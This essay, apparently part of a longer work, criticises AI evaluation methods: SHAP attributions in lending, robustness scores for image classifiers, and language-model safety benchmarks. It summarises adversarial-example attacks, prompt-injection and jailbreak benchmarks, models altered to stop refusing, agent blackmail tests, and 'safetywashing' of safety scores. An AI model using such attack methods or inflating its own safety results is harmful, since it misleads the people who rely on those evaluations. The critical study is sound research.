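A notice with two reasons would list missed payments and inquiries, but reducing card use would help more than correcting either. If the card-use figure was wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it. Fixing a factor that SHAP highlights may also change nothing. If a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, and both are, SHAP splits the penalty between them, but fixing only one leaves the penalty in place.

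Even the sign of a SHAP value can mislead. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a score equal to 2 − (x − 1)², where x and the score both average 0. Someone with x = 1 scores 2, so SHAP gives x a value of +2. That person might conclude that a higher x would raise the score further, but 2 is already the maximum.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved that this problem affects any method whose values add up to the gap from the baseline and which treats each input separately when the model only adds up separate effects. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, another common method, have both properties. LIME doesn't have both, so the theorem doesn't cover it.

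Two hypothetical models use only income to predict an applicant's chance of approval. Both give one applicant a 40% chance, and both have an average prediction of 50%. SHAP values must add up to the difference between the applicant's prediction and the average, so income gets −10 percentage points in both models. If the applicant's income rose slightly, the first model would raise the chance to 45% and the second would lower it to 35%. The SHAP value therefore can't show whether a slightly higher income would help or hurt the applicant.

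The theorem extends this to models with many inputs. For almost any behaviour near the applicant and any attribution value, a sufficiently flexible class of models contains one that has both. A user who sees only the attribution may therefore have to guess whether the output rises or falls as an input increases. In the worst case, the user's chances of correctly recognising a rising output and a falling one add up to at most 100%, which is no better than tossing a coin.

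This result concerns the worst case, so it doesn't mean that every SHAP value is useless. For a linear model, for example, SHAP gives the right direction. The theorem also assumes that the models can represent sloping lines, as neural networks can, so it doesn't automatically apply to tree models, whose outputs change in steps.

Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also ran experiments. They trained ten neural networks on each of eight data sets, five of tables and three of images. For 20 cases per network, they moved one input at a time by up to a tenth of its range and checked whether the attributions had predicted the effect. SHAP was close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. LIME and other local methods sometimes did much better on the tables, one of which contained credit applications, but no method did well on the images. The experiments didn't include tree models, so they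 are weaker evidence about a typical credit model than about a neural network.

Their alternative is to test the model directly. A lender can rerun an application with card use at 70%, 60% and 50% and see when the decision changes. This takes many runs when there are many inputs. In one of their examples, checking reliably whether any of ten pixels affects an image model takes about 20,000 runs. Testing a handful of things that a borrower can change takes few. The lender still has to test realistic combinations, since paying off a card may also reduce the applicant's savings. It also shouldn't promise approval if it may update the model before the person reapplies.

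### Proving that a model does not discriminate

SHAP values of zero for ethnicity do not rule out unequal outcomes, though a lender might present them as evidence that its model is fair. In the worked case, ethnicity received zero, but the model refused every member of one group because district stood in for ethnicity. PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports a similar concern from the US Federal Reserve, which warned that rent and employment records can serve as proxies for unfair lending.

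A SHAP value of zero for ethnicity in one person's result doesn't show that the model ignores ethnicity. A model might use only ethnicity and approve 30%, 50% and 70% of applicants from three ethnic groups of equal size. The average is 50%, so an applicant from the middle group gets a SHAP value of zero, even though ethnicity alone determined their chances. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves more generally that exact Shapley values can give zero to a relevant input and a larger value to an irrelevant one. A lender can check whether a model uses ethnicity by looking at its list of inputs, or by changing the recorded ethnicity and seeing whether the output changes.

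Unrealistic combinations of inputs can also make an unfair model look fair. Huang and Hooker studied insurance pricing using partial dependence plots, which differ from SHAP and LIME and show how a model's average prediction varies with one input. To plot the effect of age, the software assigns each age to every customer, which creates young drivers with decades of experience. The model's predictions for these impossible customers can make the plot look neutral even though its predictions for real customers vary unfairly with age. Huang and Hooker deliberately altered a model to produce this effect, which confirms that people can manipulate explanations, but they warn that the plots can also mislead unintentionally. Interventional SHAP relies on similar combinations, so it could have the same weakness.

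They recommend examining the model's actual outputs for real groups of customers, such as age bands. This is the same kind of comparison as the council's check on wrongful flags, and an attribution method cannot replace it. SHAP can still help explain a gap once someone has found it. It is useful to calculate both the conditional and interventional versions, as *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) does for a model that predicts income. If an input receives credit only in the conditional version, it is associated with the outcome, but the model may not use it.

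Attribution may not be the best starting point even for reducing a demographic gap. FinRegLab compared the traditional approach, which removes or adjusts the inputs that contribute most to a disparity, with software that automatically generates many alternative models. The software found models that were more accurate and had smaller demographic gaps.

### Whether to use a simpler model instead

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that organisations should avoid most of these problems by using models that people can understand directly. A simple example is the risk score with two points for each missed payment, which anyone can understand without the lender needing a second method to explain it. Rudin warns that trying to explain opaque models is likely to perpetuate bad practice.

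Defenders of SHAP and LIME can reply that many complex models are already in use, and that someone has to check them. A hospital that buys a model from a vendor can run LIME without seeing the code. SHAP can avoid sampling error on tree models, and the debugging experiments show benefits during development. SHAP and LIME also have no better general replacement. Bilodeau and colleagues found that simpler alternatives failed in many of their experiments too, and that without strong knowledge of the model, nobody could tell in advance which method would work.

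Even a simple points score can discriminate through a district code, as a neural network can, and its owner still has to choose a reference point for comparison before naming the main reasons for a refusal. Kumar and colleagues cite an experiment in which people predicted a model's output better when it was clear and had few features, but greater transparency made them worse at noticing its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information.

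For credit decisions, Rudin's proposal is still the right place to start, because a lender can train a simple model on the same data and compare its errors with those of the complex model. If the simple model is about as accurate, the lender has little reason to use the complex one. If the simple model would refuse many more people who would have repaid, the complex model may be worth keeping, with exact SHAP values for refusal notices, direct reruns of the model for advice to applicants, and a separate comparison of outcomes between groups.

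## Robustness scores: small perturbations, changed conditions and real attackers

Robustness concerns what happens to a system when its inputs change. People use the word for at least three properties, which need different tests.

| Property | What changes | Example for a road-sign classifier | Suitable test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resistance to small crafted changes | Every pixel, slightly, in whatever pattern does the most harm | A stop sign looks normal to a driver, but the classifier reads it as a speed limit | A search for harmful changes within a fixed limit |
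| Steadiness under distribution shift | The conditions, with nobody trying to cause a mistake | Snow, or a new camera | Labelled photographs from the new conditions |
| Resistance to attackers | Anything the attacker can afford to change | Somebody puts a bag over the sign | An attempt by skilled testers to defeat the whole system |

The best-known robustness scores for image classifiers measure only resistance to small, deliberately crafted changes to an image. They are evidence that a classifier will stay accurate in conditions such as snow, or be safe from attackers, only if classifiers that resist these small changes also tend to have those other properties.

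### What a limit of 8/255 allows

Let x be an image, y its correct label and f(x) the label that the classifier gives it. The classifier is robust at x, within a distance ε (epsilon), if

f(x + δ) = y for every change δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Here ‖δ‖∞ is the largest change to any single value in the image. Robust accuracy is the share of test images for which the condition holds. It can't exceed ordinary accuracy, because δ = 0 is allowed.

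The limit of 8 brightness steps in the first road-sign example corresponds to ε = 8/255, or about 3% of the scale. An image file stores each pixel as three values, for red, green and blue, and the limit applies to each. An orange pixel with the values (230, 120, 40) could become anything from (222, 112, 32) to (238, 128, 48), which most people would still call the same orange. The photographs in CIFAR-10, a standard test set of animals and vehicles, are 32 by 32 pixels, so each has 3,072 values. If each value can take 17 settings, the limit allows about 10^3780 versions of one photograph.

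It also excludes changes that a person would barely notice. Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel can change values along a black-and-white edge by 255 steps, about 32 times the limit. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) uses this example to show that such limits poorly approximate what people can see. A sticker on a road sign also exceeds the limit because it changes a few pixels by a large amount.

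### How RobustBench and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox work

A test program can't check all 10^3780 versions of a photograph, so it may miss a version that the model gets wrong. The score is therefore an upper limit on the model's true robust accuracy.

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) set up *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard, to stop developers from overstating their models' robustness by using weak searches. They run the same four search programs on every model in sequence, and each program tries only the images that the earlier ones failed to break. The limit is 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. One model's developers had reported a robust accuracy of 52.4%. The standard RobustBench test gave 18.5%, and a more persistent run of one of its four programs lowered the figure to 7.4%. This was an extreme case, but weak testing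 was common at the time. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) reports that better attacks defeated seven of nine defences that a leading conference had accepted that year.

The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, an open-source library from IBM, gives researchers and developers a common interface to many attacks, defences and metrics, according to *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018). It doesn't produce a leaderboard score. The user chooses which tools to apply, so "tested with the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox" means little unless the report also says which attack the user ran and how large a change they allowed.

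Developers usually raise a model's robust accuracy by training it on altered images, which tends to make it worse on unaltered ones. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) measured this drop in accuracy for 186 models on the RobustBench leaderboard. The most robust CIFAR-10 model gets 93.6% of unaltered photographs right, while the best ordinary model gets 99.5%, a difference of 64 mistakes per thousand versus 5. Under attack, the most robust model gets 75.3% right, up from a best score of 66.6% when Croce and colleagues published their analysis.

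Part of that gap comes from the two models' different designs. For 41 of the CIFAR-10 models, Bunzel could look up the accuracy of an ordinary model with the same architecture. The hardened versions were 7.9 percentage points less accurate on average. On ImageNet the average drop was 8.5 points. A buyer who sees only the robust accuracy can't tell how many more mistakes the hardened model makes in everyday use.

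### From altered images to new photographs

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) tested whether models that resist artificial changes to images also cope better with unfamiliar photographs. The study ran 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions. In the synthetic conditions, software altered existing images by adding noise, blur, simulated fog or small crafted changes. The natural conditions used unmodified images, including new photographs collected to match the original test, objects in varied scenes, and video frames.

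A model that is more accurate to begin with usually does better on new photographs too, and Taori and colleagues wanted to separate this from robustness. In their example, one model falls from 80% on the standard test to 75% on new photographs, while another falls from 90% to 76%. The second still gets more of the new photographs right, but it has lost 14 points instead of 5. They therefore used 78 ordinary models to work out what accuracy on the new photographs one would expect from a given accuracy on the standard test. They called any excess over this "effective robustness":

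effective robustness = accuracy on new photographs − accuracy expected from the standard test

If ordinary models that score 80% on the standard test typically score 70% on the new photographs, a model that scores 80% on the standard test and 75% on the new photographs has an effective robustness of 5 points.

Resistance to synthetic changes was a poor predictor of effective robustness. On the fresh set of photographs, effective robustness had a correlation of 0.24 with performance on noise, blur and simulated weather, and of −0.05 with performance on small crafted changes. A correlation of 1 means a perfect linear relationship, and 0 means no linear relationship. Results on the other natural test sets were similar overall.

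Croce and colleagues found that CIFAR-10 models with higher robust accuracy also did better on shifted images. However, they compared raw accuracy, and they noted that the more robust models were often more accurate on the standard test too. A high robustness score may therefore come with good results elsewhere because the model is generally better, in which case ordinary accuracy would have been a simpler guide.

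Hardening models by training them against small crafted changes did help in some cases. The hardened models were steadier than expected across neighbouring video frames, by an average of 6.7 points on one of the two video sets. But the training also lowered their accuracy, and among models with one common architecture, the hardened versions still scored 8.5 points lower on the hardest frames than the ordinary versions. On a test set of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of familiar objects, one hardened model beat its ordinary counterpart by 5.7 points. The benefit depends on the kind of shift, so a buyer has to test the kind they expect.

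All of these models date from 2020 or earlier, and the correlations may be different for current ones. Training on larger and more varied data was the only approach that helped across several natural shifts, and it helped only a little. In the best case on the fresh photographs, it reduced the loss of accuracy from 8.6 points to 7.5. Developers now train on far more data, so today's losses could be smaller.

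A limit like 8/255 has no direct equivalent for language models, because there is no small numerical step from one word to the next. Testers can substitute words or introduce spelling mistakes instead, but they must decide which substitutions preserve the meaning. Taori and colleagues cite earlier work by Belinkov and Bisk, who compared artificial and natural word substitutions and also found that robustness to one carried over only weakly to the other. A chatbot's resistance to typing errors is also separate from its refusal of harmful requests, which has its own benchmarks.

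### What attackers do instead

Gilmer and colleagues examined more than 50 papers on defences against small crafted changes. Nearly all assumed that an attacker receives a randomly chosen image and may alter it only within a fixed limit. Many presented this as a security problem, but Gilmer and colleagues couldn't find a real product whose attackers would need to make undetectable changes. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over. People who stream pirated boxing matches crop the picture or film a television screen, because their viewers don't mind. Spammers design images from scratch, so their images don't have to resemble an original.

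They also tested the best available defence for recognising handwritten digits, which nobody had broken within its intended limit. When they altered only the background, leaving each digit easy to read, its accuracy fell to 0%. In another test they drew a line across the image at a random angle, and typically needed about six tries to cause an error. The defence's original score was correct, but only for changes within the limit.

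If any mistake will do, an attacker may not need to alter images at all and can submit ordinary photographs until the classifier gets one wrong. This would take about 16 attempts on average with the most robust CIFAR-10 model, compared with 200 for the most accurate ordinary model, so the robust model is the easier target by this measure. Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's authors, disagreed with judging security by the number of errors. An error that an attacker can find easily, repeat at will and use against many different models may matter more than a larger number of scattered ones.

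Evidence from working systems is harder to obtain. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* that real attackers mostly use simple tactics. They searched a public database of AI incidents and found none that involved gradients, the calculations that many research attacks use to find the most damaging change. They also obtained data from a security company that uses deep learning to detect phishing websites, which imitate real ones to steal passwords. In July 2022 the system was unsure about roughly 9,000 pages. Some used decades-old tricks, but the vast majority were simply unlike anything in its training data, so distribution shift and attack were largely the same problem for this detector.

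However, the sample contains only pages that made the detector uncertain, so it would not include a carefully optimised page that the detector confidently accepted as safe. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that they can't prove real attackers never compute gradients.

Apruzzese and colleagues also point out that attackers face whole systems, while researchers usually test a model by itself. Facebook's spam detection has four layers, some of which don't use machine learning, and they report that most attacks can be blocked before reaching the last one. A spammer may never learn which layer stopped a message. Of 88 papers on attacking or defending machine learning at the top four security conferences between 2019 and 2021, only three gave a cost in dollars, and none counted the attacker's working time. Time can matter more than the number of attempts, the usual measure. In a 2021 contest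 to evade a phishing detector, the winning team needed 320 attempts but was the last to submit a solution, while the third-placed team used 608 and was the first.

More recent work reaches similar conclusions. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) still considers gradient-based attacks impractical against systems that detect network intrusions, because outsiders can't see the model's internal values or freely test inputs on it. In *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025) argue that most businesses have no immediate need for a hardened model.

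Their argument rests on a break-even calculation. Let A be the ordinary model's accuracy, z the accuracy lost by hardening it, p the share of inputs that come from attackers, and c the cost of an error on an attack divided by the cost of an everyday error. They assume that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds and that the hardened model does no worse on attacks than on other inputs. Leaving aside the extra cost of training, the hardened model breaks even when

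c × p × (A − z) = (1 − p) × z

If both kinds of error do equal harm, this simplifies to p = z ÷ A. Hardening an ordinary ImageNet model with 83% accuracy, at Bunzel's average loss of 8.5 points, would break even only if attacks made up about 10% of its inputs. The real figure would be higher, because the hardened ImageNet models in Bunzel's data averaged only 47% accuracy under attack. But if a successful attack does 100 times as much harm as an everyday error, the full formula gives about one input in 900. A bank's fraud detector could plausibly face that many attacks, while a program that sorts holiday photographs probably wouldn't. The bank would still have to check that the attacks it expects resemble the ones in the robustness test.

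### Robustness tests in official guidance

Organisations can use Singapore's AI Verify toolkit to test their own systems or have someone else test them. The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Primer* (2023) says that the toolkit "verifies claimed performance", and lists robustness among its technical tests. The foundation's *Robustness Toolbox* generates altered data that cause a model to make mistakes, then compares the model's accuracy on the original and altered data. However, its developers designed it mainly for images, and they warn users to be careful with results from tabular data because this use is "not well-tested".

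The AI Verify Foundation's *Robustness Tests*, a page of the user guide, demonstrates the tool on a sample file of credit data. The definition of robustness for images works because a photograph of a dog is still a photograph of a dog after a tiny change, but a small change in an applicant's finances can rightly alter a credit decision. If a lender refuses everyone whose estimated risk of default is above 20%, a small fall in income should change the decision for an applicant at 19.9%. A program that searches for small changes that alter decisions will find many such cases, and they aren't defects. The demonstration shows a risk that users will misread the result, but it isn't evidence that any lender has relied on the test.

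Another AI Verify test has a misleading label. The AI Verify Foundation's *Image Corruption Toolbox* adds noise, blur, rain, fog and snow to photographs at five levels of severity and reports the model's accuracy at each. It calls these "natural corruptions", but software creates them, so Taori and colleagues would class them as synthetic. A reader who sees that a classifier passed a test of natural fog could easily assume that it was tested in real fog. *Concepts of Robustness in Computer Vision*, from the rival toolkit NRTK, makes the related criticism that standard image-editing libraries ignore the physics of particular sensors. NRTK simulates those effects more closely, though users still need real photographs to check the simulation.

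Australia's guidance for government agencies calls for several kinds of test rather than one score. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Statement 28* requires agencies to test the system with harmful or incorrect inputs, introduce faults, and run it for long periods and under extreme conditions. It says they "should" also have testers try to break the system's security, but uses "must" for the other tests. An agency that followed all of this would examine both changed conditions and attackers, but it would have to design most of the tests itself.

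The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have published a technical report on the robustness of neural networks, ISO/IEC TR 24029-1. The summary in iTeh Standards' *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* lists field trials and benchmarks under realistic conditions alongside statistical measures, and says that how to characterise robustness is an open research question. Article 15 of the EU AI Act also separates resilience to errors and faults from resilience to outsiders who try to exploit a system's weaknesses, including through inputs designed to cause mistakes. It requires both of high-risk systems. A RobustBench score could support part of a claim about such inputs, but it wouldn't cover faults or the rest of the system's security.

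Vendors can be less careful. In *Advai operational boundaries calibration for AI systems via adversarial robustness techniques*, an entry in the OECD's catalogue of AI tools, the testing company Advai claims that weaknesses to small crafted changes "also signal broader system fragility" and that the methods for finding them can often reveal natural failures too. The second claim is reasonable, since a tester who examines many failures may notice, for example, that they all involve dark backgrounds. The first needs evidence for the system in question, because robustness to crafted changes was only weakly related to robustness to natural ones in Taori and colleagues' tests.

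### When the tests are worth running

A robustness score on a fixed data set, with a fixed limit on perturbation size and a fixed set of attacks, is easy to reproduce. This makes it useful for comparing training methods, and it let Croce and colleagues expose inflated results. Taori and colleagues warn against using their findings as a reason to stop this research, because crafted changes are a security problem in themselves.

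A failure is also more informative than a pass. When a search program finds a harmless-looking change that makes the classifier read a stop sign as a speed limit sign, the developer has the altered photograph and can confirm the mistake by running the classifier again. A pass means only that the programs used found no such change within the test's limit on the size of the change. A failure doesn't show how often the mistake would happen on the road, but it can be a good reason to add a safeguard, such as a map of known stop signs.

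The tests are most useful when they are designed around an attack that people already use. Gilmer and colleagues praise a spam filter that Sculley, Wachman and Brodley built to catch suspicious words that spammers had deliberately misspelled. A city that buys a road-sign classifier could similarly test it on photographs of its own signs in snow, behind branches and under graffiti. It can also run the 8/255 test, but it should report that result separately.

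## Language model benchmarks read as proof of safety or fairness

A language model's safety score depends on what the testers counted as unsafe, just as an image classifier's robustness score depends on how large a change the testers allowed. When a developer reports that its model responded safely to 95% of the harmful requests in a benchmark, it has evidence about those requests, judged by one set of rules. People often cite such scores as evidence that the model is safe or fair in general.

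### How a benchmark produces a score

Suppose a company wants to know whether its chatbot helps people commit fraud. Its staff write 200 requests that the chatbot should refuse and send it each one. A second language model, the judge, follows written instructions to rate each response from 1 (harmless) to 5 (fully helps the fraudster). The company counts a 4 or 5 as unsafe, so if ten responses are rated that high, the score is 95% safe.

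The scorer consists of the judge, its instructions and the threshold. If another 40 responses got a 3, lowering the threshold by one mark would cut the score from 95% to 75%, even though the chatbot's responses would be the same. Some projects also average several benchmarks into a single figure. HELM Safety, a public leaderboard from Stanford University, averages five.

The score then reaches people who didn't run the test. Developers publish it in system cards, the documents that accompany a new model, and auditors use it when advising on whether to deploy the model. Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate those models using standardised protocols. Khan and Hadfield-Menell find a similar emphasis on evaluation in California's SB 53 and in the safety commitments from the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. They warn that requiring evaluation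 without specifying what counts as valid evidence leaves developers a lot of freedom to choose the prompts, scorer and threshold behind their claims.

Comparing two developers' system cards is also difficult. *EvalSafetyGap* found no broad safety protocol that developers apply consistently to the leading models. Developers use different judges, for example, and allow different numbers of attempts to provoke an unsafe response.

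### The same responses under five scorers

Khan and Hadfield-Menell measured how much these choices matter. They took five benchmarks that base their categories of harm on the usage policies of major AI companies, and paired each with all five scorers, making 25 combinations. They tested 13 open models: four general-purpose chat models, three versions that other people had altered to stop them refusing, and six that developers had trained further, some for finance or medicine. Each model answered each prompt once, and every scorer judged that same answer.

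The table shows the results for the prompts from one benchmark, ForbiddenQuestions.

| Scorer | What it counts as unsafe | Responses rated unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| ForbiddenQuestions | The response gives some level of answer | 97% |
| StrongREJECT | It doesn't refuse, and is specific and convincing | About 45% |
| HarmEval | It raises an ethical concern | About 35% |
| HEx-PHI | It scores at least 4 out of 5 for complying against policy | About 29% |
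| JailbreakBench | It contains specific harmful details | About 12% |

Readers would form opposite opinions of the same text depending on whether they saw "97% unsafe" or "12% unsafe". The ForbiddenQuestions scorer also rated nearly everything unsafe when Khan and Hadfield-Menell applied it to the other benchmarks' prompts, so they left it out when comparing models.

To see whether scorers or prompts mattered more, the researchers changed one while holding the other fixed and measured how much the unsafe rates varied. The median standard deviation was about 15.5 percentage points when they changed the scorer and 9.9 when they changed the prompts. The scorer had the larger effect for eight of the 13 models, with a p-value of 0.05. They call this comparison suggestive rather than conclusive because the sample is small. The experiment also varied each scorer as a whole, so it can't separate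 the effect of the judge from that of its instructions or threshold.

JailbreakBench's scorer gave the most consistent results across different sets of prompts, probably because it applies a strict rule. But consistent results aren't necessarily valid, since a rule that requires specific harmful details will pass a response that encourages violence in general terms.

The choice of benchmark had little effect on which models ranked safest and least safe, but it had more effect on those in the middle. Google's Gemma 2 was always among the three safest, and two of the models altered to stop refusing were always among the four least safe. Among the middle models, one finance model ranged across nine positions, and another finance model and a medical model each ranged across six. A buyer is more likely to be choosing between models like these than between Gemma and a model altered to stop refusing.

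Agreement also varied with the type of harm. Khan and Hadfield-Menell checked how closely different benchmarks' rankings of the models for fraud correlated, and compared this with how closely a single benchmark's rankings for fraud and for other harms correlated. If the benchmarks measure the same concept of fraud, the first correlation should be higher.

| Type of harm | Same harm, different benchmarks | Different harms, same benchmark |
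|---|---|---|
| Fraud and deception | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Adult content | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Hate, harassment and violence | 0.39 | 0.72 |
| Political campaigning | 0.37 | 0.76 |
| Privacy | 0.29 | 0.69 |

Fraud and adult content passed only narrowly. For privacy, a model's rank depended more on who wrote the benchmark than on the type of harm. Khan and Hadfield-Menell treat this analysis as exploratory because they matched categories by name, and "privacy" may cover different things in two benchmarks.

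They also read the prompts on which the scorers disagreed most. Many of the responses explained a sensitive subject without giving instructions, or refused and then added an explanation. The explanation makes these responses unsafe under a broad rule about ethical concerns, but not under a rule that requires usable detail. Neither rule is wrong, since a school might prefer the broad one for its pupils' chatbot and a newspaper might prefer the other for its reporters.

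### Different behaviours in one number

Even with a fixed scorer, a total can combine behaviours that have little to do with each other. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) looked for a single tendency to refuse harmful requests in HELM Safety's results for 81 models. Four of the leaderboard's five data sets could plausibly measure it. On three of these, almost every model passed almost every item, with average pass rates between 92% and 94%, so the results could no longer separate the models.

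That left HarmBench, which had a pass rate of 67%. Its 398 usable items include 199 direct requests for something harmful, 99 requests embedded in a longer scenario and 100 requests for copyrighted text. Two hypothetical models show what the total can hide:

| | Model A passes | Model B passes |
|---|---|---|
| Direct requests (199) | 179 | 129 |
| Requests in a scenario (99) | 79 | 59 |
| Copyrighted text (100) | 20 | 90 |
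| Total (398) | 278 | 278 |

Both models score 70%, but model B fails 50 more of the direct requests.

Stewart and colleagues tested for this using item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each question's difficulty and each test-taker's ability. They hid a fifth of the results and tried to predict them. If a single tendency to refuse lay behind all the answers, giving each model one ability should predict the hidden results about as well as giving it three, one for each type of request. The best single-ability version assigned the actual results an average probability of about 72%, compared with about 77% for the three-ability version (geometric means, calculated from the published errors). The three-ability version did better in all five repetitions.

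Copyright items differed most from the rest. Stewart and colleagues point out that whether a model reproduces a protected text depends mostly on what it memorised in training, not on whether it recognises a harmful request. Removing these items reduced the advantage of using more than one ability but didn't eliminate it.

Combining the items could also mislead someone comparing companies. When Stewart and colleagues matched OpenAI and Anthropic models on overall ability, the two groups still performed differently on 13 items. Only one item still showed a difference when the researchers matched the models separately on each type of request. The study covers HELM's version of HarmBench, which uses two language models as judges, so the results could differ with HarmBench's original scorer.

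Sometimes the formula for the total is the problem. In 2026, Wang, Han and colleagues, in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, examined R-Judge, a benchmark that gives a model 571 records of what AI agents did and asks it to identify the unsafe ones. R-Judge's main score, F1, combines two numbers. Recall is the share of unsafe records that the model catches, and precision is the share of its "unsafe" verdicts that are correct:

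F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

In R-Judge, 52.7% of the records are unsafe. A program that answers "unsafe" every time has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.527, so its F1 is 2 × 0.527 ÷ 1.527 = 0.69. Five of the 21 models that Wang and colleagues tested had a lower F1, though all five distinguished safe from unsafe records to some extent. The same program has a balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on safe and unsafe records, of only 0.5. Anyone can run this negative control with a calculator before relying on an F1 score.

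Wang and colleagues also compared R-Judge with two benchmarks that test a model's own actions as an agent. InjecAgent tests whether the model ignores malicious instructions hidden in the material it reads, and AgentHarm tests whether the model carries out harmful tasks. Each score runs from 0 to 1, and higher is safer.

| Model | Recognises safe records (R-Judge) | Ignores hidden instructions (InjecAgent) | Doesn't complete harmful tasks (AgentHarm) |
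|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.89 |
| o3-mini | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| Mistral Large | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.24 |

Of the 18 models tested on all three benchmarks, Llama 3.1 8B ranked first on AgentHarm, second to last on InjecAgent and last at recognising safe records. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so a small model may score well partly because it can't do the task. The benchmarks test different things, so their different rankings don't make any of them invalid. But a company whose agent reads strangers' emails needs the InjecAgent result and can't rely on a good AgentHarm score instead.

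### Safety scores that track general ability

In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues asked whether safety benchmarks measured anything beyond how capable a model was. They gave each of 26 chat models a capability score, using the weighted combination of 12 standard knowledge and reasoning tests that best captured the differences between the models. They then correlated this score with the models' scores on the safety benchmarks.

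Ren and colleagues found that scores on about half of the safety benchmarks they studied were closely correlated with model capability. The correlation was 0.82 for ETHICS, which tests moral knowledge, and 0.81 for TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. A developer could therefore raise these scores by training a larger model and then advertise the result as progress on safety, which the researchers called "safetywashing". More capable models did worse on other benchmarks. They were more inclined to repeat a user's opinion and knew more that could help someone build a weapon.

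Newer studies partly confirm this. Desai and colleagues labelled 56 benchmarks, 17 of capability and 39 of safety, with the concept each was meant to measure. Those labelled with ethics, bias, privacy or unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with other safety benchmarks, although more capable models did worse on privacy and unsafe behaviour. Safety benchmarks with the same label often ranked models quite differently, and this was at least as true of models released since October 2024 as of older ones.

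Desai and colleagues also found that whether two benchmarks both used a language model as a judge predicted the similarity of their rankings better than whether they were meant to measure the same concept. The researchers don't take weak agreement between benchmarks as proof of bad design, because a concept such as bias may have several parts that don't necessarily vary together.

Wang and colleagues' results complicate the idea that safety scores mostly reflect ability. They combined scores from two tests of general knowledge. Across 21 models, the combined score had almost no correlation (0.08) with resisting attempts to get around refusals, and a negative correlation (−0.44) with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios. When they added newer models, the correlations changed to 0.34 and −0.16, but the samples were too small to establish a real change. Ren and colleagues had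 themselves found weak or negative correlations between capability and resistance to attempts to get around refusals. Researchers therefore need to check whether each safety benchmark tracks capability, and check again as models change.

A benchmark can be useful even when its scores are closely linked with capability. A more capable model may give fewer dangerous answers to medical questions, and a hospital would benefit whatever the reason. The link matters when a developer credits its safety work for the improvement. To support that claim, the developer could compare two versions of the same model, one with the new safety training and one without.

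### Risks outside the prompts

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), by Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks. Of these, 81% tested only for known risks, and 68% relied on single exchanges, although people often talk to a chatbot at length. Only 34% listed the risks they left out. Yu and colleagues coded the benchmarks by hand and describe the exact counts as indicative.

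They also found that 79% of the benchmarks relied mainly or entirely on pass rates, which don't account for how often people make each kind of request. Suppose a chatbot refuses 95% of requests for forged documents and 95% of requests for insulting messages. If it receives 100 requests for forged documents and 10,000 for insulting messages in a month, it will produce five forged documents and 500 insulting messages, but its benchmark score will be the same for both. The score also doesn't reflect that one forged document may do more damage than many insults. Only 36 of the 210 benchmarks distinguished between levels of severity, and 14 of those gave a principled justification for the levels.

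Yu and colleagues built a trial benchmark of how chatbots respond to American teenagers with mental-health problems. In scenarios about suicide attempts, a model from OpenAI and one from Anthropic each gave inadequate answers 12.5% of the time. After allowing for how many teenagers use each company's chatbot and how severe the scenarios were, the researchers estimated the potential harm from the OpenAI model at about 14 times that from the Anthropic model. This rough estimate rests on several assumptions, but it shows that a failure rate reveals little about harm without data on use.

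Weak evidence is common across language-model benchmarks. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review the 445 benchmarks whose loose definitions came up earlier. About 39% used at least some questions chosen because they were readily available. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam that bans calculators. Its questions use numbers that are easy to work with, so a model's score wouldn't predict how it handles larger numbers.

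Only 16% of the benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. If one model passes 95 of 100 safety prompts and another passes 92, the three-point gap has a standard error of about 3.5 points. Another 100 prompts of the same kind could easily reverse the order, so a buyer shouldn't choose the first model on that evidence.

### Question sets about bias

BBQ, the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, is the bias test that appears most often in recent system cards. In a typical question, the model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym together and has to say who is strong. The passage doesn't include this information, so the correct answer is "not answerable", and a model that chooses John may be relying on a stereotype. Other questions supply the missing fact, such as that Maria can lift twice as much as John.

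Ren and colleagues report that the BBQ paper clearly presented its unambiguous questions, which supply the missing fact, as a comparison for its ambiguous ones. Success on the unambiguous questions mostly requires reading comprehension and had a correlation of 0.77 with general capability, compared with −0.37 for the ambiguous questions. Google DeepMind nevertheless used results from the unambiguous questions as a safety metric, which Ren and colleagues call a mistake. They add that the paper introducing Winogender, a similar question set about gender, acknowledged the set's limits for proving an absence of bias. They conclude more broadly that such warnings do little to stop people misusing a benchmark.

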